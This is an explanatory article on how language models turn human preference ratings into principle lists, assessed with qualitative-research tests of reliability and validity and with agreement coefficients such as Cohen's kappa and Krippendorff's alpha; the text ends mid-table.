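# Reliability and validity of the principle lists that language models derive from human feedback

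## Ratings, principle lists and codebooks

Companies that build large language models ask people which of two answers is better. They collect thousands of these ratings and use them to train models and to rank models against each other. The ratings do not include reasons, so researchers have begun using language models to read them and write a short list of principles that might explain the choices. Each principle is a one-sentence rule, such as "prefer the answer with concrete examples". Some papers call the list a constitution.

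A page of principles is much easier to read than ten thousand pairs of answers, but it can be plausible and still wrong. Social scientists face the same problem when they reduce interviews or newspaper articles to a set of categories. Over several decades they have developed tests of how far to trust those categories, and most of these tests also work for principle lists, with some adjustment.

### What a rating records

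The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer a rater preferred. Suppose a user asks how to get rust off a cast-iron pan. Answer A, two sentences long, recommends steel wool, soap and a fresh coat of oil. Answer B has six numbered steps, gives an oven temperature for baking the oil on, and wishes the user luck. The rater picks B, and the dataset records only that letter for the decision. Maybe the rater liked the numbering, wanted the oven temperature, found B friendlier, or skimmed both and assumed the longer one was more thorough. Any of these reasons would produce the same record, so a model trained on many such choices could learn to number its steps, include specific details, sound friendly, or write longer answers.

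Developers train on preference pairs in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they typically fit a second model, the reward model, to the raters' choices and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Pairwise comparisons are also used to rank models. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two models' answers, and the AlpacaEval benchmark compares how well models follow instructions. None of these uses requires knowing why a rater preferred one answer, and Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, call preference data difficult to audit for that reason.

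Raters also have preferences that no developer would ask for. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people sometimes favor an assertive or grammatical answer over a true one. The paper introduces a method for identifying such preferences. A language model proposes principles after reading pairs of responses and the raters' choices between them, and the method keeps the principles that best predict those choices. Clifford and colleagues obtained a typical example from AlpacaEval data: "Select the response that uses more specific and professional language."

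### What a codebook has that a principle lacks

In qualitative research, a code is a labeled category that a researcher attaches to passages of text. A codebook is the set of codes with their definitions and the rules for applying them. A coder is the person or, in recent work, the language model run that applies the codes. MacQueen and colleagues (1998) ask that each code have five parts: a label, a definition in brief and full versions, guidance on when to apply the code, guidance on when not to, and an example. The code MARGIN, written for interviews about community life, has all five and is much more detailed than the AlpacaEval principle.

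| Part | The code MARGIN | The principle |
|---|---|---|
| Label | MARGIN, for marginalized community members | "Select the response that uses more specific and professional language" |
| Definition | Groups that the larger community views negatively and keeps, socially or physically, on the outside | None |
| When to apply | Any reference to people the community has marginalized, whether the speaker calls them outcasts, radicals, strangers or something similar | None |
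| When not to apply | Groups in institutions for health or criminal reasons (code INSTIT); groups that chose to live at the edge (code SELFMAR) | None |
| Example | A quoted remark about "outcast" drug dealers, junkies and prostitutes | None |

The row on when not to apply the code is especially useful because it distinguishes MARGIN from the two codes that a coder is most likely to confuse with it. The principle has no equivalent guidance. It joins two qualities with "and", so a coder has to invent a rule when one answer is full of exact figures and slang and the other is polished but vague. It also doesn't specify whether it applies when the prompt asks for a limerick. In the rusty pan example, the oven temperature makes B more specific, but it is unclear whether wishing someone luck is unprofessional, so two careful people could disagree, as could two models.

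Some of this bareness is deliberate. Findeis and colleagues treat the task as compression, which gives up detail to produce something short enough to read, and full codebook entries would add back part of the length. Clifford and colleagues had a model rewrite middling principles after looking at cases where each succeeded and failed. Many of the rewritten principles include an exception, which serves as a rule on when not to apply them. One favors concrete details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". The rewritten principles still lack definitions and examples.

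Language models can supply the missing parts when asked. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) had eight models each write one codebook for each of six sets of workplace interviews, 48 in all. Their template required a label, a definition, inclusion and exclusion rules and an example for every code, and software checked the structure of the codebooks. Tamme and colleagues add that such a check does not establish that the categories are meaningful or complete. Still, most principles seem to be thin because of the format researchers chose rather than any limit of the models.

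### Making categories and applying them

Qualitative researchers distinguish inductive coding, in which they develop categories from the material, from deductive coding, in which they apply existing categories.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use*, used both inductive and deductive coding on a corpus of 45,000 messages between schoolteachers and an AI platform. The inductive part followed a traditional sequence. Open coding attaches first labels to segments of text, axial coding relates and merges the labels into categories, and selective coding organizes the categories into a structure. A language model proposed labels at scale, and the researchers decided how to define and merge them. For example, the model labeled a teacher's question about how to prank co-workers "idea generation". For the deductive part,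 three trained people applied the codebook to 2,560 messages that had not been used to create it. They added five codes that the model-assisted phases had missed. The finished codebook has 72 items in 19 categories.

Principle lists involve the same two jobs, inductive and deductive coding, though papers on them seldom use those terms. A model codes inductively when it reads ratings and writes principles, and deductively when it takes one principle and one preference pair and returns a vote (first answer, second answer, or not applicable). Either job can go badly while the other goes well. Tamme and colleagues point out that a model can apply a set of categories very consistently even though the set suppresses distinctions that another model would have preserved. Good voting results are therefore weak evidence that the list was worth using, and anyone who calls a principle list "reliable"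 should say which job they mean.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a procedure gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which the result describes what people take it to describe. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid, and repeated weighing won't reveal the error.

The same could happen with principles. A model might count the longer answer as the "more specific" one whenever it applies the AlpacaEval principle. Its votes would be the same on every run, but they would measure length rather than specificity. Tamme and colleagues point out that repeated calls to one model share the same training, so their agreement cannot replace independent validation.

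Reliability is nevertheless the usual place to start. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, ask whether a set of coded data reflects the idiosyncrasies of the people who produced it or properties of the material on which others could agree as well. Until researchers have shown the latter, Hayes and Krippendorff argue, nobody can trust conclusions from the data. If a second run of the same model on the same ratings yields a quite different list, there is not much point in debating whether the original list was true. (Not all qualitative researchers accept agreement as a standard; those who practice reflexive thematic analysis do not judge their work by it.)

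Validity is harder to quantify. The textbook chapter *Validation* describes it as mostly a matter of argument. The chapter gives the most common approach as comparison with a gold standard, such as a hand-coded portion of the data.

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff further divides reliability into stability, reproducibility (called replicability there) and accuracy, according to the sources of error each captures.

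Stability is the consistency of a single coder who does the same work twice. People drift because they tire or come to understand a code differently by the hundredth interview. Most language models generate text partly at random, so two runs on identical input can differ. Testing the stability of a principle list means checking whether the same model writes the same list again from the same ratings, and whether it casts the same votes when it applies one fixed list to the same pairs a second time.

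Reproducibility is the extent to which different coders agree when they work separately from the same written instructions. In Hayes and Krippendorff's worked example, five observers read newspaper articles about an election and independently rated whether the coverage made the challenger look like a sure loser, a likely winner or something in between. Researchers usually measure this agreement with a coefficient that allows for chance. A principle list is reproducible if another model would find the same principles in the human ratings and read each principle the same way.

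Krippendorff accepts this kind of evidence only if the coders do not talk to each other and share nothing beyond the written instructions. Choosing coders who know each other well, or letting them settle doubts by consensus, inflates agreement. Language models easily meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because two runs of one model have everything in common, and models from different companies have probably learned from much of the same text. Agreement among models is therefore likely to overstate how well the written principle alone determines the verdict.

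Accuracy is how well coded data match a trusted standard. Krippendorff ranks it as the strongest evidence and stability as the weakest, but recommends reproducibility for practical use because trusted standards are rare, and a researcher who had one for all the material would not need to code it. A principle list is accurate if its principles are the ones that governed the choices. Researchers can check this directly when they have planted the principles themselves, but not with real ratings, where the true principles are unknown. Findeis and colleagues planted principles in small artificial datasets of 30 pairs each. One dataset used three arbitrary rules: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The resulting lists often matched the planted rules closely. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because it used three simple rules and the ratings were always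 consistent.

### What people do with the lists

One use of principle lists is to look for biases in preference data. Findeis and colleagues had a model generate and test 400 candidate principles, picked out by hand those that suggested a bias, and tested them on about 13,000 preference pairs. One principle favored the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to about 97 percent of the pairs from Chatbot Arena and from PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from many countries, and it matched the rater's choice in 57 to 58 percent of those cases. Findeis and colleagues call this strongly favoring long answers. The effect seems modest compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, although with thousands of pairs in each dataset it is unlikely to be due to chance. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports a similar preference for verbose answers in PRISM, in general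 arena data and in a third dataset, MultiPref. It also finds that the datasets differ on politeness: raters in MultiPref and PRISM favored politer answers, while the arena data showed almost no such preference.

Descriptions like these also shape what models learn. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extract descriptions of preferences with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks a text's numerical representation into separate features. They found that Arena users tend to vote against answers in which a model refuses a request, often in favor of toxic content. They then relabeled the harmful examples, and report a 37 percent gain in safety with no loss of general performance. If the description had been wrong, they would have relabeled the wrong examples. Clifford and colleagues suggest a more cautious use, which is to find the pairs whose predicted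 outcome changes when a different model applies the principles, and have people inspect them before training starts.

### Where the comparison is imperfect

A codebook describes text, so if a coder marks a passage with MARGIN and a colleague objects, the two can reread the passage, which contains everything they need to settle the question. People make the more ambitious claim that a principle list explains why raters chose as they did, but the raters' reasons are not written down.

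Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their principles only correlate with the raters' choices. The method does not show that any rater had these principles in mind, and several different lists may fit the same data equally well. Some of the lists they derived from AlpacaEval included a preference for verbose or redundant answers, which they doubt any rater consciously followed. They still consider such a principle worth investigating, since a model trained on the ratings may learn the pattern whatever its origin.

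Several codes can apply to the same passage without conflict, but principles can conflict because a preference pair has only one winner. When one principle favors response A and another favors response B, a flat list contains no instructions for resolving the conflict.

Tests from qualitative research can show whether coders apply a principle consistently, but not whether the principle explains a rater's choice. If a rater prefers answer B to answer A on a question about a rusty pan, coders can read both answers and judge whether B is more specific. Their agreement means the same as it would for any other codebook. To learn whether the rater chose B because it was more specific, someone would have to ask the rater, or change the answer and see whether the choice changed.

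## How a language model turns ratings into principles

The main methods for deriving principle lists work in stages, and a random draw or a setting chosen by the researcher affects the result at nearly every stage. So two careful teams could start from the same ratings and publish different principles.

### Proposing principles one pair at a time

Findeis and colleagues state the goal of Inverse Constitutional AI as an optimization problem:

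$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\mathrm{agreement}(p_o,\ p_M(c))\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ |c| \le n\}$$

Here c is a principle list and n is the maximum number of principles it may contain. p_o denotes the raters' original choices, and p_M(c) denotes the choices a model M makes when it follows the list without seeing the ratings. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. The goal is to find the short list that best helps M reproduce the ratings. Because agreement depends on M, the best list for one model may be mediocre for another.

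Trying every list is infeasible. A pool of 100 candidate principles yields about 75 million different lists of five, and a model would have to go through the whole dataset again to score each one. The algorithm instead approximates the best list in five steps: generate, cluster, sample, test and filter. The rusty pan example illustrates these steps. The rater chose answer B, which included numbered steps, an oven temperature and a wish of good luck.

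A model first reads one pair, along with the rater's choice, and suggests rules of at most ten words that might explain the choice. By default it does this with two prompts. The neutral prompt asks for the most likely rules. The negative prompt adds that the selection was meant to find bad answers, which is untrue of ordinary ratings but produces unflattering rules that the neutral prompt tends to miss. For the pan example, the neutral prompt might yield "select the response that presents steps as a numbered list" and "select the response that states an exact oven temperature". The negative prompt might yield "select the response that is longer than the task needs" and "select the response that adds irrelevant good wishes".

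All four fit the rater's choice, but the prompt affects their tone. The negative prompt probably explains why a principle from the bias study reads "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". That wording would make a rater's preference for thorough answers sound like a fault.

A model shown only one pair can also write a rule that applies to almost no other pair. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, ran the algorithm and got a principle about engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They call generation a bottleneck because the later steps discard principles but never improve them. Findeis and colleagues showed the model five pairs at a time, which improved results on some datasets and worsened them on others.

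The next step groups duplicates, because thousands of pairs produce many versions of the same rule. A second model converts each principle into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard procedure called k-means then sorts the principles into k groups. The researcher chooses k, and duplicates survive if it is too large. If it is too small, unrelated principles share a group and good ones never reach the test. K-means usually starts from random positions, so the groups can change between runs. The oven-temperature principle might land in a group with "includes precise measurements", from a pair about bread, and "gives specific quantities and times", from a pair about mixing concrete.

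In the third step, the algorithm picks one principle at random from each group and drops the others, so the oven-temperature principle has a one-in-three chance of being kept. Henneking and Beger instead keep the principle closest to the center of the group, which is more likely to be typical. In a more ambitious version, they group similar preference pairs before generating any principles, then ask the model for rules that explain three pairs together.

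In the fourth step, testing, a model reads each pair again without the rater's choice and votes on every surviving principle. Findeis and colleagues tell the model to vote even when unsure, while Clifford and colleagues allow a vote of not applicable only if a rule "truly cannot apply to either text". Both instructions raise coverage, probably by different amounts, so coverage figures from the two papers are hard to compare. To save money, the model votes on several principles in one reply, so an early vote could influence later ones. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect it to be small for comparisons.

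Finally, the algorithm removes principles that do not help or that apply to fewer than 10 percent of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n (five by default). The table gives invented results for 500 pairs.

| Select the response that... | Applies to | Right | Wrong | Net | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is longer than the task needs | 480 | 270 | 210 | +60 | Ranks first |
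| presents steps as a numbered list | 120 | 78 | 42 | +36 | Ranks second |
| states an exact oven temperature | 9 | 8 | 1 | +7 | Removed: coverage below 10 percent |
| adds irrelevant good wishes | 60 | 27 | 33 | −6 | Removed: more wrong than right |
| includes precise measurements | 110 | 70 | 40 | +30 | Never tested, because the draw passed over it |

The list has no principle about precision because the draw did not pick "includes precise measurements". A reader might conclude instead that these raters did not care about precision.

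The ranking also favors broad principles. For a dataset of N pairs, a principle with coverage v and accuracy a has a net score of N × v × (2a − 1), so a broad principle that is barely more accurate than chance can outrank a narrow one that is usually right. On PRISM, the principle favoring numbered lists was right 72 percent of the time but applied to only 18 percent of pairs, so its net score was about 76 per thousand pairs. The principle favoring overly lengthy answers was right less often but scored about 149 because it applied to nearly all pairs. This order makes sense for someone who wants to reproduce as many ratings as possible, though someone looking for the strongest influence on raters might prefer the reverse.

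When Findeis and colleagues replaced testing and filtering with a random choice of principles, agreement on the dataset about cats, green and lemon ice cream fell from 87 to 52 percent. Their default of five principles came from experiments on the same kind of artificial data, with three planted rules, and they warn that other datasets may need a different number. Clifford and colleagues chose 30 for real ratings.

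### Finding the differences before naming them

Movva and colleagues use the language model later in the process. They first look for ways that paired answers tend to differ, then have a model name those differences, and finally check which of them raters prefer.

The method again starts with embeddings, this time of each whole answer. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a list of 1,536 numbers that captures how the two differ, but no person can read it. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to compress each difference into 32 numbers, called features, and to rebuild the original difference from them as closely as it can. Only about four of the 32 features may be nonzero for a given pair, so the network has to find differences that recur across the dataset.

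Each feature's sign shows which answer has more of a trait. In the pan example, a feature that tracks numbered steps would be negative because the second answer has the numbering. If neither answer had steps, the feature would be zero. This stage doesn't use the ratings, and the features describe only what the dataset can measure. If both answers to every prompt were equally formal, no number of ratings could reveal a preference about formality.

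Movva and colleagues chose 32 features, which they call a judgment call, because a longer list has more repetition. On Community Alignment, a dataset of value-related conversations, 24 of 32 features were distinct, compared with 72 of 128. The researchers also leave out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math questions, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. A principle like "prefers the correct answer" is therefore unlikely to appear, however much raters care about it.

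To name a feature, a language model reads five pairs sampled from those with the highest values for that feature and describes how the two answers in each pair differ. With so few examples, a different sample could lead to a different description, so the procedure repeats this step with new samples until it has five candidates, then keeps the one that scores highest on a fidelity test.

The fidelity test measures how well a description matches its feature. A second model receives the description and 300 held-out pairs on which the feature is active. For each pair, it answers +1 if the description fits the first answer better, −1 if it fits the second better, and 0 if it fits neither. Fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the feature's values. A description passes if the correlation is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter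 to account for the number of features tested. Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed. The analysis excludes the others, even if they predict the ratings well.

This is the closest any of these methods comes to a standard codebook test. Like a new coder with a codebook, the second model has to reproduce another system's assignment using only the written description. But the threshold is low. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of roughly 0.18 is enough to pass, and at that level the description accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in the feature. The average correlation was higher, at 0.33, but still leaves much of the variation unexplained. The method also uses the same score to select the best of five descriptions and to decide whether it passes, so each feature gets five attempts at a threshold that corrects only for the number of features.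 Movva and colleagues advise treating descriptions as a starting point and reading the underlying pairs.

The ratings enter in the last step. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates how the probability of preferring the first answer changes with the feature:

$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

Here y is 1 if the rater preferred the first answer, z_j is the value of feature j, and ℓ_Δ is the difference in word count between the answers. The function σ converts any number into a probability, and α is a constant. The coefficient of interest is β_j. Because the regression standardizes the features, an increase of one standard deviation in feature j multiplies the odds that the rater prefers the first answer by e to the power β_j. With a coefficient of 0.4, that increase would raise an even chance to about 60 percent.

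The length term lets the regression compare answers as if they were equally long. Without it, features that mostly track length show up as preferences. Researchers should control for length if they want to know whether raters like numbered steps for their own sake, but not if they are worried that a model will learn to ramble, because the control removes the effect of length they are looking for. Inverse Constitutional AI has no such control, which is one reason its lists can contain principles about verbosity.

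A description can leave out the context that explains raters' choices. On Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than answers that did not, after controlling for length. Movva and colleagues read the examples and attributed this to the answers being off topic, rather than to a dislike of environmentalism, because the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. The embeddings cover only the answers, because adding the prompts did not improve predictions. A human codebook would probably have had an exclusion rule for this case.

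The number of features that pass the fidelity test also depends on using an autoencoder. When Movva and colleagues replaced it with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions in which data vary most, only 4.9 of 32 features passed. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, found a similar gap when they applied the approach to choices made by AI judges. In their data, 18 autoencoder features passed, compared with 4 from PCA. They tested each feature on 100 pairs where it was strongly active, which should make it easier to match descriptions to features than using a random sample of active pairs. They also trained a network to predict the judges' choices and extracted features from it. These features predicted the choices far better, but at most six of the 32 had a description that passed,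 so the differences that best explain a choice may be hard to put into a sentence.

Movva and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI on some of the same datasets and compared the top ten results from each method. On Arena data, the autoencoder found that raters preferred formatted answers and disliked refusals. None of the ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI mentioned either preference. They were broader, such as one about addressing the request with creativity and clarity. *From Weights to Words* (2026) also attaches a plain-language label to each direction in an embedding space, and it aims to let people edit what a preference model has inferred about them.

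### Rewriting principles that almost work

Clifford and colleagues try to fix candidate generation, the weakest stage of the approach that proposes principles from pairs. Their version, ICAI+, drops poor candidates early and rewrites mediocre ones.

Early filtering uses a sample of up to 100 training pairs. A model votes on each candidate principle one pair at a time, and the algorithm keeps a running count. In most of the experiments, it drops a candidate if coverage is below 2 percent after 50 pairs. It also drops any candidate whose accuracy is below 55 percent once it has more than four applicable votes. This saves money, but it can remove a decent principle after only five votes. A principle that is right 65 percent of the time in the long run has about a 24 percent chance of getting two or fewer of its first five votes right, which is enough to remove it. Whether it survives can therefore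 depend on the order of the pairs.

ICAI+ sets a much lower minimum coverage than the 10 percent in Inverse Constitutional AI, so a principle that applies to only one pair in twenty can stay in the pool. This suits principles about rare but serious matters, such as medical advice.

The model rewrites candidates with accuracy between 55 and 65 percent, using examples of their successes and failures. It is instructed to correct the failures, preserve the successes, and add conditions or exceptions where they help. The new version returns to the pool for testing. In the pan example, "is longer than the task needs" was right on 56 percent of its pairs, so it would qualify for rewriting. If it failed mostly when users asked for a quick answer, the model might write "gives fuller detail, unless the user asks for something brief".

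Some of the resulting "unless" clauses work like a codebook's exclusion rules. One principle favors concrete examples "unless the request is hypothetical, imaginative, or emphasizes simplicity", which would help an annotator judge responses to a request for a limerick. Other clauses add no guidance. One principle calls for accurate instructions "unless correctness of the instructions is itself the primary focus, then prioritize accuracy", so the exception repeats the rule. The exclusions for the MARGIN code named the code to use instead, but even a useful "unless" clause gives only the conditions under which its principle stops applying, and another principle may not cover those cases.

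An exception may also fit only the few failures that prompted it. The rewritten principle is tested on the same sample of pairs that supplied those failures, so passing is weak evidence that the exception will hold elsewhere. Rewriting does seem to help on balance, since lists of rewritten principles predicted held-out ratings better than lists of principles that had only passed the filter. However, it raised agreement between different models' votes only from 72 to 73 percent.

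The last design choice is how to pick the final list from the pool. Clifford and colleagues start with an empty list and repeatedly add whichever principle most improves a majority vote on the training pairs, until they have 30. This procedure favors principles that correct mistakes the others make, so a near-copy of one already on the list adds little. When they instead ranked the same candidates by net correct votes, the top of the ICAI+ list filled up with variations on specific details and concrete examples. Both selections predicted held-out ratings about equally well, but they would give a reader different ideas of what the raters wanted.

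### Starting from written reasons

All of these methods must infer raters' reasons from their choices alone. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both answers politely ask what that means. The rater prefers the longer one, and the rater's written comment is about tone. The shorter answer had asked the user to rephrase in English, which seemed dismissive. From the choice alone, an obvious explanation would be that the longer answer had more detail.

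Grounded Constitutional AI draws on two kinds of text written by people. The first is the explanations that raters gave for their choices in HelpSteer2, a preference dataset. A model usually turns each explanation into one general principle, leaving out details specific to the prompt. If the rater of the pan answers had written "I never know how hot the oven should be", the model might produce "give exact settings when a task depends on them". How far to generalize is still up to the model, but it starts from the detail that mattered to the rater.

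The other source is the PRISM survey, in which people described how AI should behave before they rated any answers. A model splits each description into separate principles. Bell and colleagues add these because ratings rarely reveal concerns about problems that current models already avoid. For example, raters can't reject an answer for being abusive if the dataset contains no abusive answers.

The researchers group principles from the two sources differently. For principles from raters' explanations, they set how similar two principles must be to share a group, and this threshold determines the number of groups. They don't have to guess that number in advance, though they still have to choose the threshold. For the survey principles, they use a method designed to keep different groups of values represented, with each cluster meant to stand for at least three statements.

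A model then summarizes the five principles nearest the center of each group. This removes the random draw, but the summary is a sentence that no rater wrote. Using only five principles was a compromise, because summaries of entire large groups tended to become long lists of details.

Principles from raters' explanations then face a test against the ratings. A model votes on each pair, and the score is

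$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct votes}}{\text{applicable votes} + 9}$$

The 9 penalizes principles that rarely apply. In the invented figures for the pan, this score ranks the principles quite differently from net votes, even though the raters and their votes are the same. The numbered-list principle scores 78/129, or 0.60, and the precise-measurements principle scores 0.59. The principle about excessive length, which came first under Inverse Constitutional AI, scores 0.55 and comes last of the three.

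The survey principles have no ratings to predict, so their score measures how tightly the statements in a group cluster, as a rough stand-in for consensus. Half the principles in the final list come from each source. Bell and colleagues used ten in total and describe the list as a candidate that the people affected should discuss and ratify.

### What each method checks

The four methods have quite different conditions for accepting a principle.

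| Method | What a principle must do | Where the check takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis and colleagues) | Apply to at least 10 percent of pairs and rank near the top on net correct votes | The pairs that produced the candidates |
| What's In My Human Feedback? (Movva and colleagues) | Match its feature in the fidelity test, then predict choices in a regression | 300 held-out pairs for the wording; rated pairs for the regression |
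| ICAI+ (Clifford and colleagues) | Clear low bars for coverage and accuracy, then improve a majority vote | Up to 100 training pairs, then the full training set |
| Grounded Constitutional AI (Bell and colleagues) | Predict choices when it applies, or come from a tight group of survey statements | Rated pairs, or the survey statements alone |

Nearly all of these checks concern prediction. Only the fidelity test checks whether the wording means what it should, and it compares the wording with an autoencoder's feature, not with what raters thought. Movva and colleagues also asked three outside researchers to judge 47 descriptions of features that predicted ratings, and they found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. But the researchers judged each description on its own, and two people who both find a description clear may still apply it differently.

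None of the four methods requires two annotators to agree on how to apply a principle before it is added to the list. None has a second discoverer derive principles independently from the same ratings and then reconciles the two sets, and none keeps processing new pairs until they yield no new principles. Some of the papers measure agreement or repeat their runs, but only after the lists exist, and no principle is revised because of a poor result. A related system, VibeCheck, comes closer because, according to Findeis and colleagues, it favors descriptions that several model judges apply consistently, though its main purpose is to tell models apart.

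Bell and colleagues used codebook methods elsewhere in the same project, but they did nothing similar with the principles themselves. To analyze survey answers about which principle list people preferred, researchers double-coded 38 answers, met to resolve disagreements, and agreed on a set of themes before coding the rest. In a separate analysis of model outputs, they recoded earlier outputs when new themes turned up.

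Cost is probably not the reason. Clifford and colleagues estimate that all the model calls for their published results, across six models and three datasets, cost about $250. Having a second model vote on every candidate would roughly double the annotation cost.

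## How agreement is measured

Having a second annotator vote on each principle helps only if researchers measure how well the two annotators agree. The obvious measure, the percentage of cases in which they give the same verdict, can be high even when they rarely apply the principle to the same pairs.

### Percentage agreement

Suppose two coders read the same 100 preference pairs and list the pairs to which the principle "includes precise measurements" applies. Each coder lists 10 pairs, but only four pairs are on both lists.

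| | Coder 2 applies it | Coder 2 does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 applies it | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Coder 1 does not | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The coders agree on 88 of the 100 pairs, but on 84 of those 88, neither coder thought the principle was relevant. Of the 16 pairs where at least one coder applied the principle, they agreed on only 4.

Two coders who each picked their ten pairs at random would agree almost as often. Both would apply the principle to a given pair with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and neither would with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they would agree on about 82 percent of pairs by chance. Chance agreement is higher for principles that coders apply less often. If each coder applied a principle to only two pairs in a hundred, it would be about 96 percent.

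Hayes and Krippendorff point out two other flaws in percent agreement. Agreement is harder to reach when there are more categories, so a percentage from a three-way vote isn't comparable with one from a codebook of 72 items. A score of zero also has no useful meaning, because coders would have to disagree every time to get it, and people working independently would hardly ever do that.

### Cohen's kappa

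Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far coders exceed chance agreement, as a share of the most they could exceed it by:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. For each category c, the chance that both coders choose it is the product of the shares of items they each put in it, and p_e is the sum of these products. In the example, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

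Kappa measures agreement between two coders who each put every item in one category. If one coder skips an item, the researcher has to leave that item out. With more than two coders, researchers average kappa over all pairs or use a related coefficient, Fleiss' kappa. The basic version of kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. A weighted version counts near misses as partial agreement on ordered scales, such as a rating from one to five.

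Hayes and Krippendorff have a more basic objection to the chance term, p_e. Because it uses each coder's own rates, kappa can be higher when coders apply a principle at different rates. Suppose two teams each code 100 pairs and agree on 76. In the first team, both coders apply the principle to 20 pairs, with eight in common. In the second, one coder applies it to 10 pairs and the other to 30, again with eight in common. Kappa is 0.25 for the first team and 0.29 for the second, even though the second team's coders clearly differ on how broadly to read the principle. Language models could easily differ in the same way, with one applying a principle to three times as many pairs as another.

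### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average disagreement between the values that different coders gave to the same item. D_e is the average disagreement between values drawn from the whole pool, regardless of which item or coder they came from. Alpha is 1 if coders never disagree, and 0 if two values for the same item differ, on average, as much as two values picked at random.

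For two coders making yes-or-no decisions with nothing missing, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a simple form:

$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\,\frac{o_{01}}{n_0\,n_1}$$

In this formula, n is the total number of decisions, o₀₁ is the number of items on which the coders disagreed, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of "no" and "yes" decisions. The two coders made 200 decisions on the 100 pairs, 180 "no" and 20 "yes", and disagreed on 12 pairs. Alpha is therefore 1 − 199 × 12 / (180 × 20), or 0.34, almost the same as kappa.

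For two coders with unordered categories and no missing data, alpha and kappa are approximately equal only if both coders use the categories at similar rates. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement metrics, calls them mathematically equivalent without requiring similar rates. Alpha pools the coders' decisions, so it is 0.25 for both teams that agreed on 76 pairs. Pooling treats the coders as interchangeable, which makes sense when the question is whether anyone with the same instructions would produce the same data.

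Alpha also works with any number of coders and with gaps in the data. Krippendorff gives an example in which four observers judge 12 items and 7 of the 48 possible values are missing. One item has only one value and drops out, because there is nothing to compare it with. The available values for the other 11 items give an alpha of 0.743. Gaps are common in model-coded data because replies get cut off or can't be parsed. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, warn against filling them with zeros, since a zero means the coder decided that the code does not apply.

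Researchers can also choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. In Hayes and Krippendorff's election example, the observers used a scale with four ordered steps, and when they disagreed, their ratings were mostly one step apart. Alpha is 0.76 if the calculation uses the order of the steps and 0.48 if it treats them as unrelated categories. Because the same ratings can produce such different values, an alpha is hard to interpret unless researchers report how they weighted disagreements.

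### When one category is much more common

In a survey described on the University of York teaching page *Measurement in Health and Disease*, 94 schoolchildren reported whether they had ever smoked, once on a questionnaire and once in an interview. The two answers matched for 91 percent of the children, which gives a kappa of 0.80. The coders in the principle example had nearly the same percentage agreement but a kappa of only 0.33. The children's kappa was higher because many had smoked and many had not, so chance agreement was only 57 percent and there was more room to exceed it.

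Some researchers treat this drop in kappa as a defect. Menzner and Leidner model coders who know the right answer but get 10 percent of their decisions wrong. If the code truly applies to half the items, kappa is 0.64. By their formulas, it falls to 0.39 if the code applies to a tenth, although the coders are just as careful. The lower kappa may be unfair to the coders, but it describes the data well, because half of a coder's "yes" decisions on the rarer code are mistakes. Anyone who uses those decisions to pick out examples will pick many wrong ones.

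Two popular alternatives calculate chance agreement differently. The prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes it at 50 percent, which reduces the formula to 2p_o − 1. Gwet's AC1 sets it at 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" decisions, so chance agreement falls as a code becomes rarer. The table applies these measures to the original example and three variations on it.

| Two coders, 100 pairs | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
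|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each applies the principle to 50, with 44 in common | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Each applies it to 10, with 4 in common | 88% | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
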